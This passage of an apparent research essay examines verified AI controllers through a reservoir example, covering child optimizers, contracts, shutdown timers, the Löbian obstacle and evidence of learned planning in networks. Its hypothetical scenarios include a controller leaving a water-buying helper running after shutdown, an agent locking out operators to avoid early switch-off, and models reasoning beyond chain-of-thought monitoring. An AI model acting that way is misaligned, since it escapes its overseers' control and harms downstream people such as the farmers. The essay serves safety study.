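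D is hard to draw. On the two-room task, Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data, and the share of problems that the planner solved and then lost again fell from 52% to 37%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. A larger D catches more of these sequences but excludes more useful policies. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) makes this objection to methods that avoid uncertain regions, and proposes repairing the model with human judgments about which imagined events look realistic. In tests on ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%, which still leaves errors that a planner could find.

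Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous, complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That is a reason to expect that such a model can exist, but the engineers may not have it, because the knowledge may be in the controller's network and not in the model they verify against.

The remaining option is to check during operation that the model still fits. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes continual verification, which updates its estimate of the model's error as data arrives. In the paper's example, a delivery robot finds a rarely used shortcut that the model wrongly predicts to be safe from forklifts, and the verifier has to mark the route as uncertified. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and notes that current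 error estimates are often static and assume that the data will not change.

Looking again and replanning can help a lot. On the two-room task, a planner that stopped each search after ten rounds, then planned again from wherever the first plan had left it, succeeded 88% of the time. But the agent could recover from a failed first attempt, and replanning helps only if the error shows before it does serious harm. Suppose a storm raises the reservoir by five percentage points a day more than the model predicts. If the level starts at 70%, the engineers have four days before it passes 90%. If the planner has kept it at 88%, they have less than ten hours, and the level could pass 90% before the controller's next daily reading.

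## What if the controller trains or builds other optimizers while it runs?

A controller can also create new agents after the engineers have finished their proof. In the Open Agency Architecture, it does so by design.

### A policy that trains its own workers

Kolly and Segerie describe how the verified top-level policy creates narrow agents for detailed tasks, such as writing code, moving a robot arm or talking with a patient. The policy writes a reward specification for a task, and a new agent trains on that specification in a simulator that runs a small part of the world model at higher resolution. The top-level policy may not need its own sensors, because it mostly receives abstract feedback on whether its agents succeeded.

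Every agent has a time limit. Kolly and Segerie's examples are a minute for a narrow agent and a week for the top-level policy, although davidad's 2022 draft considered decades for the top level. If the result is bad when time runs out, people can delete the top-level policy and start again. Ideally, each agent would also stay within one part of the environment and one level of abstraction, and several policies would have to agree before acting, like the triple-redundant computers in an aircraft.

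Suppose the reservoir's main controller trains a new program every day to run the pumps from 1 p.m. to 6 p.m. The main controller is the parent and the pump program is its child.

### Proving the parent safe before the child exists

The verifier has to treat the child optimizer's behavior as part of either the controller or the world. Treating it as part of the controller requires the child's policy, which doesn't exist yet. Otherwise, the world model has to predict the behavior of a network that hasn't been trained.

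One solution is to cover every child the parent could create. There are too many to check one by one, since even a tiny network with 1,000 weights, each with 256 possible values, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ versions. The verifier can instead assume that the child may do anything its equipment permits, and prove safety for the worst sequence of actions. If the pumps can move at most 0.2% of the reservoir's capacity per hour, no child can move more than 1% in five hours, and the proof may succeed. If the child can also open the main gate, the proof will probably fail, because the worst possible child would empty the reservoir.

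The alternative is a contract, a condition on the child's behavior that the engineers write in advance. Let contract C require that the child's pump commands move at most 1% of capacity and that it sends none after 6 p.m. The proof then has two steps:

1. The engineers prove that the parent is safe with any children that keep C.
2. Before each child acts, a checker verifies a proof that this particular child keeps C. If there is no such proof, the parent runs the pumps on a fixed schedule instead.

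The engineers complete step 1 once, without knowing how any child will work. In the certificate described earlier, step 1 means that the expected danger score rises by at most c per step under every child behavior that C allows.

The proofs may leave a small probability of failure. Let ε₀ be the limit on the probability of a violation while all children keep C, and let η be the limit on each child's probability of breaking C. With N children,

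P(violation) ≤ ε₀ + Nη

The term Nη treats every broken contract as if it caused a violation. The engineers accept a total of 0.001, so if ε₀ is 0.0004, the children may contribute at most 0.0006 between them. With 30 children a month, each may break C with a probability of at most one in 50,000. If the parent creates a child every minute, there are 43,200 in 30 days, and the limit for each is one in 72 million. A child that runs for a minute is probably easier to verify than one that runs for an afternoon, but the checker has to approve far more of them, each to a much stricter standard.

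The engineers can also enforce C from outside, with a fixed device that limits the flow and cuts power to the pumps at 6 p.m. The device works for any child, much as the check around a built-in solver works for any solver, so η then depends only on how often the device fails.

Sometimes the child can keep C only if the parent cooperates, for instance by leaving the intake closed while the pumps run. Each program's proof then relies on the other program's behavior. This reasoning is valid, despite looking circular, if each proof relies only on what the other program did in earlier minutes. If each relied on what the other did in the same minute, both programs could break their conditions at once without contradicting either proof.

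None of this limits internal search in the child, and every new child is another chance to select a dangerous policy. Suppose the parent draws children from a trusted source in which one candidate in 10,000 is dangerous and a fifth of all candidates pass. By the earlier bound, the risk is at most 0.05% per child, or 1.5% for 30 children. The bound reaches 100% at 2,000 children and then gives no information, and a parent that creates one child a minute would reach that number in less than a day and a half.

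### Children of children

Suppose the pump program has access to the water company's network. During the afternoon, it writes a script that opens the intake every night, and leaves the script on a server. The pump program still satisfies C because its own pump commands moved less than 1% of capacity and stopped on time. But C does not apply to the script, so the parent's proof does not account for the water the script lets in.

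The engineers can extend C to require that any program the child creates also satisfies the extended C, so the limits apply to every generation. But each program has its own limit, and the amounts they may move add up. If every program may create two more, the tenth generation has 1,024 programs. Each may move 1% of capacity, so together they may move more than ten full reservoirs. The contract therefore needs to set a single allowance and a single deadline for a child and all its descendants together.

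Arbital's article on mild optimization proposes a similar rule. Building a second AI that optimizes hard should not count as mild, even if it takes little effort, but building one as mild as the first could. The article adds that even a thermostat puts a little optimization into its surroundings, which makes it hard to say where the rule should start to apply.

Any such rule depends on what counts as creating an agent. Tyler observes that people have an intuitive sense of where a person ends, but that the boundary is harder to draw for a machine with helpers and contractors. Tyler proposes that the machine treat the machines it builds as part of its own body and make sure they are switched off too, and that it keep track of its contractors and tell them to stop. At the reservoir, a script on a server is clearly something the child created, but an email that persuades a farmer to run a pump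 is harder to classify.

Limiting the child's outputs avoids most of this difficulty. If the pump program can send only a number between zero and the maximum pump speed, over a dedicated wire, it cannot put a script on a server. This approach works less well for other tasks in the Open Agency Architecture, because an agent that writes code has to output programs, and an agent that talks with patients has to influence people.

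### A helper that outlasts its task

A reader of Armstrong's 2011 post pointed out that a satisficer that builds a resource-gathering maximizer to reach its bar may leave the maximizer running afterwards. Something similar could happen at the reservoir in a dry month. The controller predicts that it will meet only 93% of demand, which is below the bar. On day 3 it sets up a purchasing program that buys water rights from farms upstream and earns a reward for every cubic metre. The town gets 96% of the water it needs, and the reservoir stays between 10% and 90%. The controller shuts down on day 30, but the purchasing program keeps buying, and by autumn the farms have no water left.

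This plan passes the 30-day specification, because purchases on day 31 cannot change the probability of a violation in the first 30 days. The proof would still hold even if the world model perfectly predicted the purchasing program's behavior, including the ruin of the farms in autumn. The performance bar makes the problem worse, because the controller would have failed it without the helper.

The strawberry example's clause forbidding any other high-level effect could exclude the purchasing program only if the engineers extend the model and the specification beyond the shutdown date. Tyler describes a dilemma here. A machine whose goals include the state of the world after its shutdown has a reason to build helpers to manage that world, but without such goals it can push its problems past the date, like the planner that leaves the reservoir nearly empty on day 30.

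A verified controller can avoid part of the dilemma because its score and its safety specification can cover different periods. The engineers could score the controller for 30 days but require the specification to hold for 90. Managing days 31 to 90 would then not raise the controller's score, but the verifier would reject a plan whose helpers were too likely to cause a specified harm in that time. The proof would have to cover whoever runs the reservoir in those 60 days, and it would not rule out harm that a helper causes after day 90.

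Tyler suggests that before the machine is switched off, it should enter a quiescent state, in which its utility depends on not doing what used to earn it utility. For instance, on days 29 and 30 the reservoir controller could lose reward for every cubic metre that anyone buys on the town's behalf. It would then have a reason to stop the purchasing program, and the engineers could check whether the purchases had ended. But a program that pauses for two days and then resumes would pass this test. Tyler expects such measures to be effective but not to remove all risk, and also recommends switching the machine off regularly for inspection.

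### Rewards with a deadline

In the Open Agency Architecture, a narrow agent has an incentive to shut down because its reward turns negative if it has not moved to a shutdown state by a certain time.

Suppose the pump program earns between 0 and 1 for each of the T = 300 minutes from 1 p.m. to 6 p.m., and pays a penalty K if it is still on afterwards. A policy that always shuts down on time earns at least 0. A policy that fails to shut down with probability f can expect at most T − fK. If at least one policy always shuts down, the best policy must therefore satisfy

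f ≤ T/K

With K = 300,000, the best policy fails to shut down on at most one afternoon in 1,000. To meet the limit of one in 50,000, K has to be 15 million.

As Kolly and Segerie explain, this is a shutdown timer, not a shutdown button. A button is harder to design because the agent may gain by stopping people from pressing it or by getting them to press it. With a timer, the agent can't change when six o'clock comes, and it has no reason to tamper with its clock, since that would only make it miss the deadline and incur the penalty.

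The deadline discourages slow bids for power, as it does for the planner, but not quick ones. Locking out the operators might take only two minutes, and that could be worthwhile if the agent expects them to switch it off early.

The reward does much less to control the agents that the pump program creates. The penalty depends only on whether the pump program itself is off, so it doesn't apply if a helper is still running at seven. The deadline can even give the pump program a new reason to build a helper, if it can never be completely sure that it will shut down properly. With a penalty of 15 million, a one-in-a-million doubt lowers its expected reward by 15 points, as much as it earns from 15 minutes of perfect pumping. It may then be worth building a small program that keeps checking after 6 p.m. that the pump program is off. A larger penalty makes shutdown more reliable but also strengthens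 the incentive to build this checking program.

The pump program may also trade away access to the pumps. An outside forecasting service with no deadline might offer a better forecast for this afternoon in return for permanent access. The program has no use for the pumps after 6 p.m., so it accepts.

The engineers could count the pump program as shut down only when everything it created has stopped, although they would again have to define "created". The calculation also applies only to the best policy, whereas training usually finds an approximation. That approximation could act as if it had no deadline in situations unlike its training. The reward therefore cannot replace the proof that each child keeps C.

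### Can a policy trust a successor's proofs?

In the contract method, a checker approves each child before it acts. A more ambitious design would let the parent approve a successor that uses its own proofs to judge its plans and its own successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this kind of design in a 2013 paper on tiling agents. A property tiles if each agent passes it on to the next. The paper's agents take an action only if they can prove it will achieve their goal.

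Suppose parent and child both write their proofs in a formal system S, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. The parent knows that the child will act only after proving in S that its plan is safe. To approve the child in advance, the parent has to conclude that all those plans really will be safe. It therefore needs the following principle for every statement A of the form "this plan is safe":

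If S proves A, then A is true.

Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system S can prove this principle for a statement A only if it can already prove A. So the parent can confirm the principle for plans it can prove safe itself, but it cannot approve in advance every plan the child might later prove safe. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, also applies to the parent's own future proofs, so it doesn't arise from anything specific to the child.

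The parent could give the child a weaker formal system that S can prove reliable. The child would then have to give its own child a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, argues that the problems with delegating proofs are easy to fix, but those with delegating actions are hard. If an assistant finds a proof that an action is safe, the parent can check the proof line by line and then act. Designers can also program the parent to act knowing only that such a proof exists. To delegate actions, however, the parent has to endorse every judgment the other agent might make. One solution is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

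Weaver also gives a solution that lets the second agent act. It replaces truth with assertibility, a weaker property that a statement has if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Weaver's system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, though not that they are true. The first agent may act once it has proved that the action makes "the goal will be achieved" assertible through k layers, where two layers means it is assertible that the statement is assertible. The next agent must prove this with only k − 1 layers, which is slightly stricter. If k were an ordinary number, the layers would eventually run out, so Weaver's system never gives k a definite value. Weaver admits that this is nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard solution.

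The obstacle also affects formal logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential statements. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

Another way to avoid it is to give up certainty. Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on this to sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility. In the simplest result, the agent chooses its whole policy at the start, and its expected utility depends only on its outward behavior. For any policy that involves self-modification, another behaves identically without it and so has the same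 expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

That result allows the agent to be indifferent, which is what makes satisficers unreliable. Demski and colleagues object instead that an agent that fixes its whole policy in advance never has to trust a later decision it cannot predict, while realistic agents do have to. They also prove a version of the result for agents that choose one action at a time, but it assumes that the agent's separate choices coordinate well, so it takes for granted much of the trust they wanted to explain.

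*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a more basic objection. It argues that proofs about the environment rest on arbitrary prior probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Checking against a set of world models reduces a proof's dependence on any one prior but does not remove it, and a successor that uses the same set inherits the set's mistakes.

### How the obstacle affects a verified controller

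Whether the obstacle matters at the reservoir depends on what the checker accepts. If it accepts any proof in S that a child keeps C, the engineers have to assume that whatever S proves about C is true in order to show that the parent is safe. They cannot prove this in general within S, so they need a stronger system. They can do that once, before they deploy the parent, and no program in the chain has to repeat it.

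The engineers can also avoid the question by accepting only one fixed kind of certificate, such as a danger score that meets the three conditions described earlier. They prove once that any such score limits the risk. After that, the checker only has to verify that each new score meets the conditions. The same checker can approve every later generation without its standards weakening.

The obstacle returns if the controller is allowed to replace the checker, perhaps with a faster one that accepts new kinds of proof. The engineers can forbid this and review any new checker themselves when the 30-day period ends. The controller then improves more slowly, but it never has to rely on proofs in a system as strong as its own.

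Even if every approval is sound, the chain preserves only the properties in the contract. If C only limits the flow and sets a deadline, the checker will approve a child that meets both terms, whether it follows a timetable or searches through millions of schedules. Like a satisficer's rule, C is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. After a month, the newest child may search much harder than the controller the engineers verified, even if every child has kept its contract.

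## Do controllers small enough to verify already contain search?

The reservoir planner searches because an engineer programmed it to. Researchers have begun to study whether trained networks learn to search without being programmed to. For verified control, it also matters whether those networks are small enough to prove safe.

### A network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. Programs that play it well usually plan ahead.

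In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it a planner or a model of the rules. It learned only from rewards and solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84% for an earlier design that had a built-in mechanism for simulating future moves.

One of their tests for planning was whether extra time helps. They made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept computing, and its success rate on harder levels rose by about 5%. A simpler network with memory showed no such gain.

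This hints at planning, but a set of complicated habits could also need a few steps to settle. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. Each main probe had 160 parameters and saw only the activations for one square of the board. One kind predicted whether the player would later step onto that square, and from which side. Another predicted which way the player would push a box off it. The predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes improved when the network had extra time.

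A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the activations. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. They then altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. In the most responsive layer, this sent the player along the long route in 98.8% of trials and the box in 80.6%. Random alterations of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

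*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the network with 1.29 million parameters. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours, which suggests that it had learned to give itself more time to plan.

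### Does the network compare plans?

A network can follow a plan without comparing it with others. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used "search" only for a process that generates several plans, evaluates them and selects the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network they studied does not do this, because they could not find where it represents the value of each plan.

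Much the same team later traced the mechanism in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that some channels in the network's memory correspond to directions of movement. For example, a high activation at a square in the "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

The network builds a route in several steps:

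1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Its weights extend these fragments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. A wall produces a negative activation, which spreads back along the fragment and erases it, so that another route can grow.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger activation survives.

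When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

This is a simple form of internal search. The network represents competing routes and scores each by the strength of its activations, and the player follows the route with the highest score. The 2025 paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and the activations a learned value function.

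That value function differs from the reward. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points, but the activations do not record a route's length. The network tends to choose the route that connects first, which is usually the shorter one. The researchers used this tendency to make it choose the longer of two routes.

So the learned score differs from the one used in training, which Hubinger and colleagues had warned could happen. The difference is harmless here because both scores favor getting boxes onto targets. Finding search in this network does not show that it has a goal it would pursue at the expense of solving the puzzle.

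### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a network that suggests moves with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

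Researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. In each, they replaced Leela's activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. If the square held information needed to find the correct move, Leela gave that move a lower probability.

The choice of move depended heavily on the activations at the square where the player's *following* move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing them in one of the middle layers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. For other squares, excluding those directly involved in the alteration or the immediate move, the effect was at most equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also read the player's best following move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

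These results show that Leela looks ahead along a good line of play, but not that it compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the signal was weak by then. In 609 puzzles chosen to study alternative moves, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other. This would be expected if the network considers both lines, but nobody has located a score for each.

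Look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers find the right move but its final output is a different one. The look-ahead works normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favor safer-looking moves. When the researchers counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed it controls the output would have predicted the wrong moves. A proof about behavior avoids this mistake because it concerns the final output.

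Unlike the Sokoban network, Leela also had a search program as its teacher. It was trained to predict which moves that separate program would examine most. A small network trained to imitate the reservoir planner would be in the same position, and it might reproduce some of the planner's search as well as its decisions.

### Planning a word in advance

Language models write one word or word fragment at a time, but some words depend on later ones. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model needs to represent "accountant" in some form before it writes "an".

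In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used such sentences to test Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of the later word that both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it. Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features that represent "accountant" made correct answers less likely, and amplifying them fivefold helped models that had failed.

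Longer plans were rarer. The larger Qwen models correctly completed more than half of a set of rhyming couplets, but showed little sign of planning the second line around its rhyme. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", represented "rabbit" before writing the next line and then wrote a line that led up to it.

Size helps with planning, but it isn't the only factor. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) measured how much information about the coming rhyme is available at the line break. The measure rose from 0.11 in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in a 27-billion-parameter one. But *What's the plan?* (2026) found rhyme planning at the line break in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and not in the similarly sized 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

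These tests detect a word the model has already selected. They don't show that it compares candidates by a score, so they are weaker evidence of search than the Sokoban results.

The frontier models of late 2026 can do far more reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Neither study identifies the kind of computation that replaces the written steps, but together they make it unsafe to assume that a model does no planning because its written reasoning contains none.

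### Do language models stop at "enough"?

The original worry about satisficers was that an agent given a modest target might maximize anyway. Researchers can test this directly, without looking inside the model.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on simple tasks modeled on biology and economics. In one, a model has to keep a quantity near a target while random changes push it away. At each step it reads the current value, chooses an action and sees a reward that falls if the value is too low or too high.

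In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that both models they tested mostly succeeded with one target but failed repeatedly with two independent targets. The models often balanced the two quantities well at first, then began to push one up without limit, and sometimes neglected the other. Once a model had started to do this, it usually didn't recover. One model consumed more at every step.

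The result resembles a maximizer's behavior, but it may have a different cause. One explanation Pihlakas and colleagues consider is that the models increasingly imitate their own recent actions. A model that keeps extending the sequence 5, 10, 15 will eventually overshoot any target without comparing plans. They also suggest that the models default to maximization when a task confuses them. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

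*SimulCost* (2026) reports a related failure in a more practical setting. Language models had to choose settings for physics simulations, and every attempt added to the cost. Some models found an adequate result early but kept looking for the best one, despite explicit instructions about the cost. Others made the opposite mistake, accepting the first result that looked stable and missing lower-cost solutions.

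A language model told to hold a target may not hold it, though there is no uniform tendency to maximize. For the reservoir, it is more worrying that the failures start late. A controller could balance supply and water level for two weeks, pass a two-week test, and then start overfilling the reservoir in the third week. A proof covering all 30 days would rule this out, if anyone could produce one for a model of that size.

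### How large a network can a verifier handle?

VNN-COMP, the competition that Dalrymple cites as evidence that such proofs are possible, has included networks of very different sizes. One long-standing benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks that recommend turns to avoid aircraft collisions, each with 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, more than Leela has.

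However, the proofs about VGG-16 concern narrow questions, such as whether small changes to some pixels of one photograph can change its label. Each proof covers a single run of the network. A controller's output affects its next input, so a verifier has to follow each decision through the environment and back into the network. Any overestimate of what could happen at one step widens the range of possibilities at the next.

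Proofs about such closed loops typically involve much smaller networks. ARCH-COMP, another verification competition, has a standard problem in which a network controls the acceleration of a car following another car. The network has five hidden layers of 20 units, or about 1,800 parameters. The tools have to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions.

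Neural certificates, which are danger scores like V but computed by a network, remove the time limit. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained policies together with certificates and proved that the policies reach a goal and avoid unsafe states with at least a given probability over an unlimited period. The policies had two hidden layers of 128 units, or about 17,000 parameters, and controlled simple systems such as a pendulum.

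These cases are representative, not records. They suggest that the reservoir's 30 daily decisions are not the main obstacle. It may already be possible to verify a small network that takes the level, the flow and a short forecast as input. Verification gets harder as the network grows and as the verifier has to track more quantities.

### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally planned to expand this reach itself by spending part of its £59 million budget on a team to develop AI systems that produce verified controllers.

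ARIA dropped that part in November 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive without it. Dalrymple already thought that probably none of the applicants would be selected when a colleague suggested stopping the process altogether.

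The programme later also cancelled its planned second round of projects on physical systems, which were meant to show that developers could offer powerful AI through verified controllers instead of general chat access. According to its page, AI progress had made it unrealistic to hope that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available. Existing projects continued. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

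In May 2026, Ammann published a successor to Dalrymple's thesis. It moves the £18 million intended for machine learning into open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where AI makes attacks easier and verified software has already worked. For example, verified components from the HACMS programme withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. Ammann also gives a political reason for the change, that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely.

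Controllers for physical systems remain a later aim, and possible applications include water and wastewater operations. But the thesis warns that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, and recommends neural certificates instead.

ARIA abandoned verified controllers, though not because anyone had shown them to be impossible. Its programme was designed to test the idea on trained controllers, and will now produce less evidence about how large such controllers can be.

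### Is writing the proof still the hard part?

AI systems have become very good at writing proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). If AI can write formal proofs that long, a shortage of people who can write them is unlikely to be the main limit on verified control.

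Neural controllers are hard to verify for other reasons too. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases with one idea, but a trained network's weights come from many small adjustments, and there may be no single idea that explains why the network is safe. If there isn't, the verifier has to divide the possible situations into pieces and calculate a bound for each. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that even simple questions about a common type of network are NP-complete, which means that no known method answers all of them quickly.

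In the reservoir example, dividing the water level into 80 bands gives the verifier 80 cases. If it also has to divide nine other quantities, such as flows, forecasts and the contents of the controller's memory, into 80 bands each, there are 80¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁹. Good methods avoid checking most of these separately, but a better proof writer does not eliminate this growth in work.

AI can still help by proposing a danger score V, dividing a system into parts with separate contracts, or training the controller and the certificate together so that the network is easier to verify. It can also replace the network with an ordinary program that comes with a proof. If the network is unsafe, no prover can certify it, but a counterexample can guide the next round of training.

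Under the last option, a scheduling program written by an AI agent may well contain a solver, but the search would then be in readable code rather than in the weights. As proofs become easier to produce, people will also have to put more of their effort into the specifications and assumptions, as noted in Ammann's thesis. For the reservoir, that includes noticing that the river has been left out.

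### Comparing the sizes

| Network | Parameters | What researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller in ARCH-COMP | About 1,800 | Proof of a safe distance for 50 decisions |
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | Proofs about single decisions |
| Policies of Žikelić and colleagues | About 17,000 | Proof for an unlimited period |
| Sokoban network | 1.29 million | Learned comparison of routes |
| Leela | 109 million | Learned look-ahead |
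| VGG-16 | About 138 million | Proofs about small changes to single images |
| Largest Qwen-3 model with strong results | 14 billion | Planning of a later word |

The Sokoban network is about 75 times as large as the largest closed-loop controller in the table. None of these studies shows learned search in a network small enough for the closed-loop proofs described here.

The size gap between the Sokoban network and the policies with certificates is smaller than it looks, because most of the network's parameters do no planning. About 0.8 million belong to a final stage that turns the finished plan into a move, which leaves about half a million for building the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar behavior in a version with one layer instead of three, a change that removes around 300,000 parameters by Guez and colleagues' count. This would leave roughly 200,000 for planning, about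 12 times as many as in the policies with certificates.

The gap is larger in the number of values a verifier would have to follow. The Sokoban network applies the same few weights repeatedly at every square. Its three layers hold 32 values for each of 100 squares and update them three times before every move, which makes 28,800 values per move, compared with 300 hidden units in an ACAS Xu network. The Sokoban network also carries its plan from one move to the next, so a certificate would have to account for thousands of stored values, rather than the two numbers needed for the pendulum.

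None of this matters for a single Sokoban level. The game has no randomness, so if the network always makes its top-rated move, running it once on that level proves what it will do. The hard part is covering every possible level, just as the reservoir's engineers have to cover every pattern of rain.

Small size does not rule out search either. Guez and colleagues compared their network with one that had far fewer parameters and a planning procedure built into its structure. The smaller network solved 97% of the problems on large mazes. A network with two hidden layers and no memory has little room to build and revise a plan, so the smallest verified controllers probably follow something closer to fixed habits. This is less certain for small networks with memory, which can reuse the same weights for many steps of computation. The conditions that favor learned search, such as varied situations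 and pressure towards compact policies, could apply to them too.

When engineers add search to a controller on purpose, they can already get a behavioral guarantee even if that internal search is far too large to verify. They can put a check on each action, like the one around the cruise controller's solver. This would work equally well around a network as large as Leela, because the verifier only has to analyze the check, the backup and the environment.

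## Can the internal mechanism be checked or restricted instead?

The reservoir planner and the lookup table that copies it choose the same valve settings in every situation, so any proof about the behavior of one also holds for the other. Engineers who want a controller without internal search have to check how it computes its settings or build it so that it cannot search.

### What a controller does and how it does it

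Testers who see only a controller's inputs and outputs can gather evidence about whether it keeps the water level above 10%. Whether it ever compares schedules depends on how it works internally, and testers learn little about that, apart from hints such as slow answers on difficult days.

A ban on internal search can therefore achieve less than people expect, because it would rule out the planner but allow the table, which drains the river just as completely.

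The same ban can also be too strict, because many harmless controllers do a little searching. For example, the ACAS Xu networks score five recommendations to the pilot, and the system issues the one with the best score. A more sensible rule would limit how many alternatives a controller compares and how far ahead it looks.

No general test can tell whether an arbitrary program obeys a ban on planners, even if the ban is clearly defined. For any program X, one can write a controller that runs X and starts a planner if X finishes. A test that could always tell whether such a controller will start its planner could also tell whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. Rice's theorem extends this limit to every non-trivial question about a program's behavior, meaning what it computes.

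A real controller has finite memory, so in principle someone could step through all its states, but even a controller with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ of them.

Simple restrictions are much easier to check. A short script can confirm that a controller's code has no loops, calls no other program and makes at most 200 comparisons. This check will reject many harmless programs that contain a loop, but a program that simulates thousands of schedules cannot pass it.

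### Tables, trees and shallow networks

Arbital's article on mild optimization gives a demanding condition for trusting a satisficer to stay mild. The satisficer must do all its thinking with fixed, known algorithms that satisfice and definitely don't maximize, and it must not build anything more complicated than a pocket calculator. The simple rule with two water levels meets this condition, and a lookup table or a small decision tree (a series of yes/no questions where each answer determines the next) can too.

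A table doubles in size with each yes/no variable added. With 20 variables it has 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. With 100 it has about 10³⁰, far more than anyone could store. For the reservoir, 100 water levels, 20 river flows and 5 kinds of forecast for tomorrow make 10,000 entries. If the controller uses a separate forecast for each of the next seven days, the table grows to about 156 million entries.

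A decision tree saves space when most variables don't matter in most situations. If it checks at most ten yes-or-no variables before reaching a decision, it has at most 1,024 endings, however many variables there are. But some rules don't fit into a small tree. A tree needs 2¹⁰⁰ endings to determine whether an odd number of 100 switches are on, although a program with a loop can count the switches in 100 steps.

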